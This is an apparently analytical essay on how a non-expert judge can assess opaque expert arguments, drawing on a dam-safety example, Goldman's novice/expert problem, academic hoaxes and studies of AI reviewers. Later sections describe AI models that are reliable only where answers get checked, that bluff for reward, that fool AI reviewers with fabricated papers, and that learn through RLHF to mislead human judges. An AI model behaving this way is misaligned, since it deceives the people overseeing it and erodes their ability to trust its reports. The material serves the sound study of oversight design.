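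One revision is usually enough. If the manager misses the flaw in a clear false report one time in ten, and reads each new draft afresh, an obfuscator with three attempts succeeds 27% of the time. That is higher than an opaque score of 0.15, so the obfuscators would go back to sending clear false reports. The manager should also limit what a revision may change. STOC does not let authors use the video to add claims, correct errors or supply missing proofs, and a similar limit would stop the engineers from quietly replacing an argument that failed.

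**An exemption for outside checks** protects true arguments that nobody can make clear to the manager. If a reliable reviewer or a proof assistant has confirmed the conclusion, the manager no longer needs to follow the argument. But in the previous calculations, honest experts stop explaining themselves if the company pays for every review and uses the verdict as the score.

Charging the speaker for the review removes that danger. Suppose the fee is worth 0.3 points to an engineer, a report that passes review scores 1, one that fails scores 0, and an opaque report without a review scores 0.15. Honest engineers who can write clearly still prefer to, since they get 0.75 that way and 0.7 with a review. The 18 honest engineers who cannot write clearly will pay for the review, since they get only 0.15 without it. The obfuscators will not pay, because their reports would fail. The company's return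 rises to 0.58 per report, from 0.46 when it paid for reviews of all 58 opaque reports.

This arrangement still works if the reviewer is wrong one time in ten. An obfuscator would get an average of −0.2 from a review and so would not risk it, while the 18 honest experts would get 0.6. The company's return would be 0.56. The reviews were not worth their price in the earlier example, where the company sent every opaque report to the same fallible reviewer.

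The advantage depends on the engineers knowing whether they are right. If the 40 engineers with false conclusions believed them and paid for reviews too, the fallible reviewer would pass four of their reports, costing the company 12 of the 16.2 it gains from the true reports that pass. The manager should also choose the reviewer, even though the engineers pay, because a firm that depends on the engineers for its next job has a reason to pass their reports.

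## Deferring to the speaker or to another expert

If a manager hires a reviewer because nobody at the water company can follow the flood statistics, the manager will usually have to take the reviewer's word. If the reviewer says the dam is unsafe and the engineers say it is safe, the manager faces the novice/expert problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether anyone in this position can have good reasons for believing one expert over the other. John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that laypeople can have grounds for thinking one expert has better reasons for a conclusion than another, even if they lack those reasons themselves.

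### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use, but a speaker with something to gain can imitate all of them. Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* discusses experts whose interests differ from those of the people they advise, and Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) discusses skilled imitators of expertise. The table applies their points to the dam.

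| Evidence | What the manager can still use | How an obfuscator can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments | Whether each side answers the other's objections | Prepare a confident reply to everything |
| Agreement among other experts | How many agree, and whether they reached their views separately | Recruit supporters who repeat one source, or dismiss a real consensus as groupthink |
| Credentials | Whether a licence is genuine and covers dams | Set up a body that awards titles, or hire someone with real ones in a neighbouring field |
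| Interests and biases | Who pays each expert, and what each loses by being wrong | Fund respectable research, and accuse the other side of bias too |
| Track record | Past predictions that anyone can now check | Publicise the successes and dispute the failures |

Checking credentials screens out impostors but seldom settles a dispute between qualified people. Levy notes that opponents of mainstream climate science had the support of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. People rely on credentials most when testimony is hard to follow, as the mock jurors did, so the manager should check that credentials meet the job's requirements and then give them no further weight.

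To show why an expert's interests matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions 5% of the time, compared with 38% for those funded by nonprofits. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. Still, a reader learns little when a company-funded report avoids an unfavourable conclusion, because nearly all of them do.

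Often every available expert has an interest in the outcome, so knowing this does not help the manager choose between them. Changing what experts lose by being wrong can be more useful. Guerrero recalls the story of Chinese airline officials who had to prepare their company's computers for the year 2000 and were on a plane as the year began. Their passengers did not need to understand the software to have a reason to trust it. The dam engineers could accept financial liability for a failure, but this would matter less to them if the flood that tests the wall might not come for 50 years.

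### Judging who handles objections better

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a belief. A listener has *direct* justification after seeing that the premises are true and support the conclusion, but the manager cannot assess the flood statistics this way. *Indirect* justification comes from how the experts perform. Suppose the reviewer answers every objection from the engineers, but they never answer the reviewer's. The manager cannot tell whether the answers are correct. But the reviewer's superior knowledge would explain the pattern, and the expert who knows more is more likely to be right.

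Goldman means more by this than skill at debating. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing more.

How much the manager can learn from how well each speaker handles objections depends on who is speaking. Suppose that between sincere engineers, the one with the right answer handles objections better 80% of the time. Doing better is then 4-to-1 evidence that an engineer is right. If coaching lets speakers with wrong answers do better half the time, the manager learns nothing. If it lets them do better 70% of the time, a manager who sides with whoever does better will usually be wrong.

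Guerrero points out that coaching can achieve almost anything here, because the listener is not following the content. A coach can train an expert to reply confidently even when they have no answer. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts can debate too.

A judge who counts specific rebuttals would also mark down an honest debater who cannot name the false step in an obfuscated argument. If the dishonest debater also invents a specific objection to each step of the honest argument, the dishonest side will appear to know more.

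The manager can reduce the advantage of coaching by holding the exchange in writing over several days, so that speed and manner matter less. A third engineer could then say whether each reply addresses its objection, without having to decide whether the dam is safe. The manager would be deferring on a smaller question, and could put it to several people.

### Counting experts

Suppose an engineer is right 80% of the time, and the manager has no idea whether the dam is safe. If the engineer says it is safe, the odds that it is are 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second, equally reliable engineer independently agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. Goldman shows that a follower who repeats whatever the first engineer says does not raise the odds.

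In his analysis, the second opinion multiplies the odds by

The strength of the evidence from a second expert's agreement is the chance that the second expert agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the chance that the second agrees with the first if it is false.

A blind follower always agrees, so both chances are 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, even with 20 followers. The odds also stay the same if someone agrees with the first engineer only 40% of the time, as long as that figure is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. To add evidence, the second expert must have some chance of noticing an error that the first one missed. They could run a separate test or check the first engineer's reasons for faults.

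The larger group of experts can have the weaker case when its members rely on the same source. Ten engineers who all use one flood model may provide no more evidence than a single engineer. In that case, if two others disagree after making independent measurements, and everyone is 80% reliable, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the two.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he gives a qualified defence of the practice. He argues that dependent opinions sometimes add something and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption.

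Someone who only repeats an expert's claims can still add evidence by having chosen which expert to follow. Suppose half of all senior engineers are right 90% of the time and the other half only 50%. The manager does not know which kind is speaking, so the senior's claim has a 70% chance of being true. The manager then learns that a junior engineer, who repeats everything this senior says, chose between one senior of each kind and had an 80% chance of choosing the better one. This raises the chance that the claim is true to 82%, although the junior has never examined the dam.

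This example fits the formula, because the junior is more likely to have chosen someone who is right, and so to agree with them. But it shows that a person can copy everything someone else says without being a non-discriminating reflector. Once the manager has taken the junior's choice into account, further agreement from the junior adds no evidence.

*Belief dependence* (2019) offers a more practical test. Under this test, if a novice could have predicted with certainty that 20 people would agree, their shared opinion is worth only as much as the opinion of one of them. Before opening a second firm's letter, the manager can ask whether that firm could realistically have disagreed.

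The manager also needs to choose which experts are asked. If one qualified engineer in ten would call an unsafe dam safe, the speaker can collect three supporting letters by approaching about 30 people and showing only the favourable replies. If the manager picks three engineers at random and they judge independently, the chance that all three call it safe is 1 in 1,000. Guerrero proposes a public register of experts, with their credentials and records, from which courts and journalists could draw names at random.

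Randomly chosen experts may still share a teacher, a textbook or a source of income. Levy adds that it takes knowledge of a field to judge whether its members depend on each other too much. Scientists have to rely on colleagues' results all the time, and outsiders can easily mistake this for groupthink.

### What a track record shows

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check an answer that only experts can work out today. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens.

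Suppose an engineer has made ten predictions that events have since settled, and nine were right. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets exactly nine out of ten with probability

10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 38.7%,

and one who is right 60% of the time does so with probability

10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 = 4.0%.

The record is therefore about 9.6 times as likely to come from the 90% expert as from the other kind. If the two kinds are equally common, the engineer has a 91% chance of being the better kind, and the engineer's next answer has an 87% chance of being right. If only one expert in ten is the better kind, these figures fall to 52% and 75%. So even after an impressive record, the manager's confidence in the next answer can be only about the 75% needed for approval.

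The ratio also assumes that nobody selected the record for its success. If a firm employs 20 engineers who are each right 60% of the time, there is a 61% chance that at least one will get nine or more questions right out of ten. The firm can send that engineer to the meeting. The manager should therefore ask for the firm's complete record, including the questions it declined to answer.

The number of possible answers to each question matters too. Someone guessing on ten yes-or-no questions gets at least nine right about once in 93 attempts. If each question has ten possible answers, this happens about once in 110 million attempts.

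Most importantly, the 9.6 to 1 ratio applies only to questions like those already settled. The engineer may have predicted how much water would seep through the wall each spring, which the company could measure a few months later, but the manager needs to know how the wall would behave in a flood of a kind nobody alive has seen. The manager can learn little from past dams that are still standing. An unsafe dam with a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year has a 90% chance of surviving ten years, so ten years without failure favours "safe" over "unsafe" by only 1.1 to 1.

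In Levy's everyday version of the problem, a driver can tell that the mechanic's new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

#### AI systems that know what gets checked

Even a long record on checkable questions may not show how reliable an AI speaker is on questions its developers cannot check. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on everything, and another is right 90% of the time when its developers can check the answer but 60% of the time when they cannot. Both are equally likely to get nine out of ten checkable questions right, so a judge cannot use that record to choose between them. A thousand more checkable questions would not help, because both models would be expected to get about 900 right.

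The difference can arise without any plan to deceive. Training corrects a model's mistakes where someone can find them and may reward plausible mistakes elsewhere, as it did in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments when bluffing earned more reward than honesty. A human engineer might also take less care over work that nobody will inspect, but professional habits and fear of being found out later probably limit this.

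To learn more, developers have to find the answers to some questions that the model couldn't have recognised as checkable. For example, they could mix in questions that look as if nobody will ever check them, and pay experts to work out the answers. The resulting record would cover only questions that experts can settle with enough effort, and it would apply only to the version of the model tested, since retraining may change the model's behaviour.

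### Fields that outsiders cannot test

Some fields never produce a result that an outsider can recognise as a success. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field *obvious* if ordinary people can test it and *subtle* if they cannot. Axe-throwing is obvious, but number theory may be subtle because most people cannot tell a good proof from nonsense.

Outsiders can sometimes test a subtle field through a neighbouring one. People who cannot judge particle physics can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build reactors rely on particle physics. A field that outsiders cannot test, either directly or through a neighbouring field, is a *cognitive island*, where only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen suggests morality and aesthetics as likely examples. High-end finance before the mortgage crash may have come close to being one.

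On a cognitive island, people with poor judgment tend to choose poor advisers, who then strengthen their mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can trap diligent, honest people. A developer could create one by choosing an AI reviewer based on how often it agrees with the developer's own verdicts on questions that have no answer key, because a reviewer with the same blind spots would score very well.

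People who already know something about the subject can sometimes tell that a speaker knows more than they do. Nguyen describes a student whose adviser keeps raising arguments that the student had not thought of and, after reflection, finds better than the old ones. This gives the student a reason to think the adviser knows more, even though the two end up agreeing. A complete novice cannot use this method, and a reader who is too easily persuaded may misuse it.

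Levy is more pessimistic about novices in general. Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when experts judge disputes outside their own field, where they are usually unreliable. Levy argues that novices who use Goldman's criteria to settle a dispute between experts are doing much the same thing with less knowledge. The criteria only help people extend trust they already have. People who trust a licensing board will trust the engineers it licenses, so even a careful licence check will mislead them if the board is bogus. Levy would therefore stop looking for a solution and work on making reliable experts easier to recognise, much as trade associations and food laws helped buyers who could no longer know every seller personally.

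This argument is persuasive about long public disputes such as the one over climate change. Those disputes last partly because easy tests could not end them, and the people who profit from doubt have had years to learn what the public looks for. The manager is in a better position, because a new dam report has no such history and the manager can choose the reviewer, the questions and the order in which people see the evidence. The manager still has to trust somebody at the start, such as the licensing board. An AI speaker trained against one judge is more like Levy's imitators, since training can teach it which signs of expertise that judge rewards.

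### Asking another AI model

A second AI model can review an argument quickly and cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this on 5,003 judgments about essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and similar material that people had already graded. They compared language models with *decision models*, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Because the two kinds of model are designed differently, they might make different mistakes.

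The models mostly made the same mistakes. When a decision model called Jev was wrong and most confident, three inexpensive language models from different companies gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Passing uncertain cases to a second model improved accuracy very little, because there were few cases where the second model was right and the first was wrong. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best cut-off with hindsight, such combinations beat the best single model by at most 2.7 percentage points. Using the companies' more expensive models as the second reviewer gained at most 1.7 points.

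Some of these "errors" may be differences in grading habits, since the researchers counted any departure from the human grade as a mistake. On essay-style scales, most models gave lower marks than people did. The material was also much easier to follow than a disputed flood model. But the result fits earlier work that Rao and Callison-Burch cite. In 2025 Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues reported the same year that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

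A judge should therefore choose a second reviewer for being right where the first is wrong. Suppose a company has 200 settled cases, and its first reviewer was wrong on 40 of them. It tries two candidates for second reviewer and, for new cases, plans to act only when both reviewers agree:

| Candidate | Right overall | Right on the first reviewer's 40 errors | Cases where both reviewers agree | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
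|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 of 200 | 6 | 188 | 34 (18%) |
| B | 150 of 200 | 24 | 142 | 16 (11%) |

Candidate A is more accurate than Candidate B but barely improves on the first reviewer's 20% error rate. It was right on six of the 40 cases the first reviewer got wrong, and would have been right on about 32 if its errors were independent of the first reviewer's. Candidate B halves the number of wrong verdicts that get through but leaves 58 disagreements for a person to settle, compared with 12 for Candidate A.

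The company can also give the reviewers different work so that their errors differ. One could read the engineers' argument while another calculates the largest likely flood from the original river records, without seeing the engineers' figure. Neither should see the other's verdict before reaching their own, because a reviewer who takes another's verdict on trust may simply copy it. A computer check or a laboratory test is often a better second opinion than another model, since it can fail for different reasons.

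### When to defer, and what it does to explanations

Deference works best when the expert has a good record on the same kind of question, has something to lose by being wrong, and could not make the argument clear to this judge. In *Experts*, Grundmann gives the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs. A judge who knew his record would have done better to believe him than to insist on an explanation.

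The judge should adopt the probability that the expert's track record supports, which may be lower than the expert's stated confidence. For the engineer with nine correct predictions out of ten, that probability was 87%, assuming good and mediocre experts are equally common. The company could approve the engineer's reports at that probability if the new question is like the old ones.

But even justified trust can discourage explanation. In the worked example, clear reports score 0.75, so an engineer whose opaque reports score 0.87 will not write clear ones. This matters because good engineers also make honest mistakes, and about 13 of every 100 reports from such an engineer would be wrong. If 70% of the reports were clear, the manager could check about nine of the wrong ones and would catch eight. That would save the company 24, but the manager would also wrongly reject about three sound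 reports.

The company can keep getting explanations by paying for them separately. A bonus of 0.13 for a clear report would make it slightly more rewarding than an opaque one, even for an engineer with an excellent record.

If the manager defers to an independent reviewer instead, the engineers have to convince the reviewer. They may stop writing for the manager, but they will still have to explain the flood statistics to another engineer, provided the reviewer fails work that nobody could check. If the reviewer also relies on the engineers' reputation, the engineers no longer have to explain the statistics to anyone.

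## Testing the rule with planted nonsense and planted sound work

The water company's rule now gives an opaque report a score of 0.15 unless its engineers pay for an outside review. The manager could test the rule by slipping in some reports of known quality and counting the verdicts. For decades, academic hoaxers have sent nonsense to journals and counted the acceptances, but they have rarely also sent sound work to see whether the journals reject it.

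### A parody in *Social Text*

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies, claiming that quantum gravity has progressive political implications. In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal explained that it was a parody, written to see whether the journal would print an article "liberally salted with nonsense" if it sounded good and flattered the editors' beliefs. For example, he linked the axiom of equality in set theory to feminist politics, although the axiom only means that two sets with the same elements are the same set. He thought any physics or mathematics student would see through the article, but the editors did not ask a physicist to read it.

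Andrew Ross, one of the editors, explained their decision in a message that Windward (1996) forwarded to a mailing list as *Re: Sokal article*. They had found the article "a little hokey" and would have rejected it as outdated if a humanities scholar had sent it. Because it came from a physicist, they took it as a sincere attempt to find support in philosophy, and they did not think they had to judge its scholarly worth. They asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophy and most of the footnotes, and he resisted. Some months later the journal, which did not use outside referees, printed it anyway in a special issue on the "Science Wars".

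By the editors' account, they published the argument without judging it, and readers could easily take publication for approval. They also partly deferred to Sokal's profession by making an exception for a physicist. In *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*, Sokal disputed some of their chronology and said that their explanation, if true, might be more damning than the incident itself.

Teri Reynolds, a doctoral student who worked on both physics and literature, argued in a letter in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996) that the editors should have refused the article even if its physics had been right, because it made no effort to be understood. Her rule, a full opacity penalty, would have excluded Sokal's article, but also a correct one by a physicist who wrote badly.

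### Hoaxes in larger numbers

In 2017 and 2018 Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian wrote deliberately flawed papers for journals in gender studies and related fields. One claimed nearly 1,000 hours of observation in dog parks. According to their own account, *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018), they wrote 20 papers. When the project ended, journals had accepted seven, seven were still in progress, and the hoaxers had given up on six.

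Lagerspetz (2020) went through the reviews and correspondence they had published and counted 19 manuscripts, 28 submissions and 21 final decisions. He also noted that Lindsay had once put the number of submissions at 48, apparently including early attempts that the project's website leaves out. The success rate depends heavily on which of these figures you use:

| What you count | Accepted | Success rate |
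|---|---|---|
| Papers that were either accepted or given up | 7 of 13 | 54% |
| All papers | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Journals' final decisions | 7 of 21 | 33% |
| Submissions on the project's website | 7 of 28 | 25% |
| All submissions, by Lindsay's figure | 7 of 48 | 15% |

The reviewers mostly deferred to the authors about the data. Lagerspetz found that inventing results was the surest way to get a paper accepted, and points out that a reviewer has no real way to recognise invented results. When reviewers of the dog-park paper asked how the author had collected the data, the hoaxers made up more details. Checking the references would not have helped either, because they were all real.

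The reviewers also improved the papers. Lagerspetz counted 37 reviews, averaging 1,037 words, with 97 suggestions for further reading. The hoaxers followed this advice until their papers no longer looked like the work of amateurs. Lagerspetz concludes that they ended up testing their own ability to learn how to write a credible paper in a neighbouring field.

The accepted papers may also have been less absurd than the hoaxers claimed. *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* (2023) compares the papers with what the hoaxers later told the press. The hoaxers said the dog-park paper proposed training men like dogs, but the paper calls the training "purely metaphorical". Another paper was supposed to show that journals would condemn men for being attracted to women, but it described customers making crude sexual remarks to waitresses, which many reviewers would reasonably consider a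 problem. Accepting a planted paper is a less clear mistake if its conclusion is defensible, though the data were still invented.

In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a bogus scientific paper to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors a fee. By the time he published the results, 157 had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013) reported that most of the acceptances involved little or no peer review. A journal that accepts papers without reading them gives every paper the same score, as a judge using the base rate does, but its score is 100%. Critics complained that Bohannon had not tested any subscription journals, so nobody could tell whether open-access journals were worse.

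Subscription publishers later published nonsense papers generated by a program called SCIgen. Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it to produce random computer science papers, with figures and citations. In 2005 they submitted two of these to a conference. According to MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade*, the organisers rejected one and accepted the other as a "non-reviewed" paper, so here too an abstention was treated as an acceptance. Other people then used the program to pad their publication lists. Physics Today's *More than 120 fake science papers removed from databases* (2014) reported that the publishers Springer and IEEE were withdrawing about 120 such papers found by the computer scientist Cyril Labbé. In Scientific American, Labbé pointed out that all of them had appeared in subscription publications.

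This still does not supply the comparison that Bohannon's test lacked, because nobody knows how many SCIgen papers the subscription publishers rejected. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* later found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers and estimated that they made up 75 in every million published computing papers, but the share of submitted fakes that publishers accepted is again unknown. Publishers had retracted or quietly removed only 46 of the 243.

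### Physicists marking a sociologist

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. He could talk about their work but could not do their calculations. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) tested whether people like him could pass for specialists. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes the test he took himself. A physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another gravitational-wave physicist, and nine more physicists read the anonymous answers. Seven of the nine could not tell which answers were Collins's, and the other two picked him as the physicist.

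Collins's answers may well have been good, so this was not a hoax in Sokal's sense. A second test, in 2015, is more useful because it included weaker answers. Nine people answered eight new questions. Markers who did not know who wrote each answer gave it 1 to 4 points, for a maximum total of 32. The table gives average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
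|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists put Collins close to their colleagues and well above everyone else. The markers in the last column gave every group about the same score. They assessed each answer individually, but giving every answer the same base-rate score would have separated the groups about as well. Counting how often they approved of weak answers would not have revealed this, because they were no more generous to weak answers than to good ones.

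Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of a book by Collins and Robert Evans, objected that the imitation game excluded mathematical questions, which would have exposed a sociologist at once. So the test shows only what a judge can learn from conversation. The reviewer also thought a physicist from another field would referee a paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test. Collins's later results give this little support. Two physicists from other specialities marked the 2015 answers, and one gave almost the same total to every group. But two markers are very few, and refereeing a paper is a different task from marking short answers.

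Collins also describes how specialists treated a real paper they distrusted. In 1996 Joe Weber published a paper linking his earlier claimed detections of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Those claims had already lost him his colleagues' trust, and when Collins asked around, he found that nobody else had read the paper. The physicists were judging it by Weber's track record. An outsider would have had no reason to dismiss it, and nearly 20 years later it still passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server. The physicists' rule saved them time, but it would also have made them miss a true result from Weber.

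### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had an AI model write machine-learning papers about experiments that never took place. They told it to use one of five tricks, or all of them at once. Three OpenAI models then reviewed each paper. To set a pass mark, the researchers had the same three models score 200 real submissions to a 2025 conference, and chose the mark that would pass a share of them closest to the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7%.

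| Trick | Accepted | At least one reviewer suspected something |
|---|---|---|
| Claim extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 39.5% |
| Compare only with weak rivals | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| Add impressive statistics | 53.5% | 31.8% |
| Polish the presentation | 44.0% | 30.6% |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 51.7% |

With a slightly lower pass mark, the acceptance rate for extraordinary improvements was 82%. Even at the stricter mark, every kind of fake did at least as well as real submissions.

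In most of these acceptances, the reviewers failed to detect invented results, as in the dog-park case. They saw only the text and could not run experiments, and a paper with extraordinary results would deserve acceptance if the results were real. The hidden gap in a proof is closer to the dam manager's problem, because the flaw is on the page. The reviewers accepted papers with such a gap slightly more often than real ones.

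The concerns reviewers raised often had no effect on their scores. When the model o3 raised a concern about a paper's integrity, it still gave an acceptance-level score between 26% and 52% of the time, depending on the trick. To address this, Jiang, Feng and colleagues recommend that editors require a senior reviewer to approve any paper with an unresolved concern.

They also ran a test with 50 fabricated papers and 50 real ones. When o3 had only to decide whether a paper contained fabricated or unsupported material, it flagged 98% of the fakes but also 84% of the real papers. At those rates, if one submission in 100 were fabricated, only about one in 86 flagged papers would be fabricated. When o3 also had to write a full review, it flagged 82% of the fakes and 45% of the real papers. GPT-4.1 flagged no papers when given the same combined task.

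Asking for a fabrication check alongside the review made warnings more common, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. Half of the papers were real, so some of the extra acceptances may have been correct. These rates may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

### What the hoaxes leave out

The Sokal, Bohannon and grievance-studies hoaxes included no sound papers, so they could not detect false rejections, and a journal that rejected everything would have passed all three. They also had no comparison group. Lagerspetz argues that without one, we can't tell whether the targeted fields are easier to fool than others, and notes that the Bogdanoff twins published much-doubted work in respected physics journals.

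Sokal admitted that his experiment was uncontrolled, and a single success is weak evidence of how often a journal would print nonsense. A journal that would print only one in 20 nonsense articles still has a 5% chance of printing the first one it gets. But one article was enough to show that *Social Text* had no way to catch bad physics, and Ross's account of how the editors handled it supports this. Sokal later accepted that the hoax did not discredit the whole field.

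"Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship" also concedes that its study was not particularly controlled, but argues that the reviewers' comments are more revealing than the acceptances. This is reasonable, since a comment can show why a reviewer liked a paper. But to know whether the comments were unusually bad, we would need to see what the same reviewers wrote about sound papers.

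Hoaxes also expose different faults, which need different remedies. The literary theorist Stanley Fish objected that Sokal had abused the trust on which scholarship depends. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel replied in *Lingua Franca* that referees have to trust a report of an experiment because they generally cannot verify it, but Sokal reported no experiment. Everything wrong with his article was visible in the text. On this distinction, *Social Text* needed a reader who knew physics, whereas the journal that published the dog-park paper needed to see the original records, because a better reader might not have helped.

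### An audit with four kinds of report

A fair test of the manager's rule needs reports that are sound and clear, sound and opaque, unsound and clear, and unsound and opaque. The table shows the average scores each rule would produce if the manager scored clear reports as in the worked example.

| Rule for opaque reports | Sound, clear | Sound, opaque | Unsound, clear | Unsound, opaque | Comparison that reveals the fault |
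|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty | 0.95 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Sound and clear with sound and opaque: good work fails because it is hard |
| Base rate | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.31 | Sound and opaque with unsound and opaque: being right earns nothing |
| Defer to the speaker | 0.95 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | Unsound and clear with unsound and opaque: hiding a flaw raises the score from 0.1 to 1 |
| Abstain | 0.95 | No score | 0.1 | No score | What happens to the two opaque kinds afterwards |
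| Pay a reviewer who errs one time in ten | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Sound and clear with sound and opaque: a gap of 0.05 does not repay the effort of writing clearly |

The manager should first compare the scores of the sound and unsound clear reports. If they are similar, the manager is not following reports that seem easy, and the choice of rule for opaque ones hardly matters. Collins's lay markers and the audiences for laboratory nonsense would probably have failed this check.

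To check whether judges defer to reputation without noticing, the company can give some of them an opaque report under a famous firm's name and give others the same report under an unknown firm's name. Any difference in the scores comes from the name.

Apart from soundness and clarity, the four kinds should differ as little as possible. The company could start with an old report that independent engineers have confirmed, and make a second version with an error planted in one decisive step. A writer then produces a clear and an opaque version of each. No judge should see more than one of the four. Before the test begins, an engineer has to confirm that the rewriting has not introduced or removed a flaw, and someone with the manager's background has to confirm that the opaque versions are hard to follow. Both should work from the final text, so that nobody can argue afterwards about what the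 report said, as people did over the grievance papers.

Some of the sound but opaque reports should be hard to follow because their subject is difficult. A judge may treat a difficult derivation differently from an easy argument that was deliberately muddled, and the company most needs to handle the difficult derivations well.

Reports with invented data belong in a separate group. A report that describes invented tests of the concrete is a fair item if the manager's procedure includes asking the laboratory for certificates. But if the manager sees only the text, no rule could catch the invention, and mixing these reports with the others would make a good rule look bad.

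#### How many reports the audit needs

If the manager accepts none of 30 planted fakes, the true false-acceptance rate could still be close to 10%. At a true rate of p, the chance of accepting none is (1 − p)³⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of fakes gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, in this case 10%. That rate was costly in the worked example, so a perfect score on 30 fakes does not rule out a costly error rate.

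To bring the limit down to 1%, the manager would have to reject 299 fakes in a row. If one of the 30 gets through, the limit rises to about 15%.

Comparisons between the four kinds are even less precise. If the manager approves 28 of 30 sound, clear reports and 20 of 30 sound, opaque ones, the gap is 27 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 46. Thirty of each kind means 120 reports, which is more than a water company would see in years, though several companies could share a set. With fewer reports, the manager can still discover a large fault, such as approving every opaque report from a well-known firm.

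### Deceiving the reviewers

Sokal defended his deception by arguing that his sources were real, his quotations were accurate, and editors should judge ideas regardless of who believes them. This defence does not cover invented data. Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian, who wrote the grievance papers, at first thought their deception was justified. When journalists and two journals asked for proof of the listed authors' identities, they decided that continuing would be "outright lying" and went public.

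Lagerspetz applies the usual ethics of experiments and treats the editors and reviewers as the subjects. They should have given informed consent or, if the experiment made that impossible, it should at least have done them no harm. Instead they lost time, and some were publicly embarrassed. By his figures, the reviewers wrote about 38,000 words of advice on the fake papers. He also objects that the hoaxers did not disclose who paid for the project.

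The company can avoid most of this by asking for consent in advance. The manager agrees to receive some planted reports over the coming year without being told which they are, and the company counts the time spent on them as paid work. A colleague keeps the list and steps in before any verdict on a planted report takes effect, so no planted report can change the water level. The company should use the results to correct the rule and not publish the names of judges who were fooled. Judges who expect planted reports may be more careful than usual, so the reports should be rare, and the error rate may rise if the audits stop.

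Jiang, Feng and colleagues warn that fabrication checks may wrongly flag honest authors who write in a second language, and they want authors to have a right of appeal. They also withheld the full program that wrote their fake papers, because someone could use it to commit fraud.

Their test didn't require anyone's consent because only AI models reviewed the papers. A developer can likewise test an AI judge on thousands of planted arguments at little cost, but has to keep writing new ones because the judge may have memorized the answers to any that appeared in its training data.

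## Testing the rule against speakers trained to win

A rule can pass an audit with planted reports and still fail once speakers learn from its scores. The audit measures how the judge handles typical wrong arguments, while training rewards speakers for finding the unusual ones that get through. Suppose 2% of the ways to write a false dam report would fool the manager. An audit would show a false-acceptance rate of about 2%. But an engineer who could submit 100 versions and see every score would have an 87% chance of finding one that works, and could write later reports the same way. No human engineer gets 100 attempts, but an AI model in training may get thousands.

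### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this effect with human judges and models that are small by today's standards. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, with automatic rewards meant to imitate human judgment. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

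| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (points) | False acceptances before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from careful evaluations of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward learned from general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

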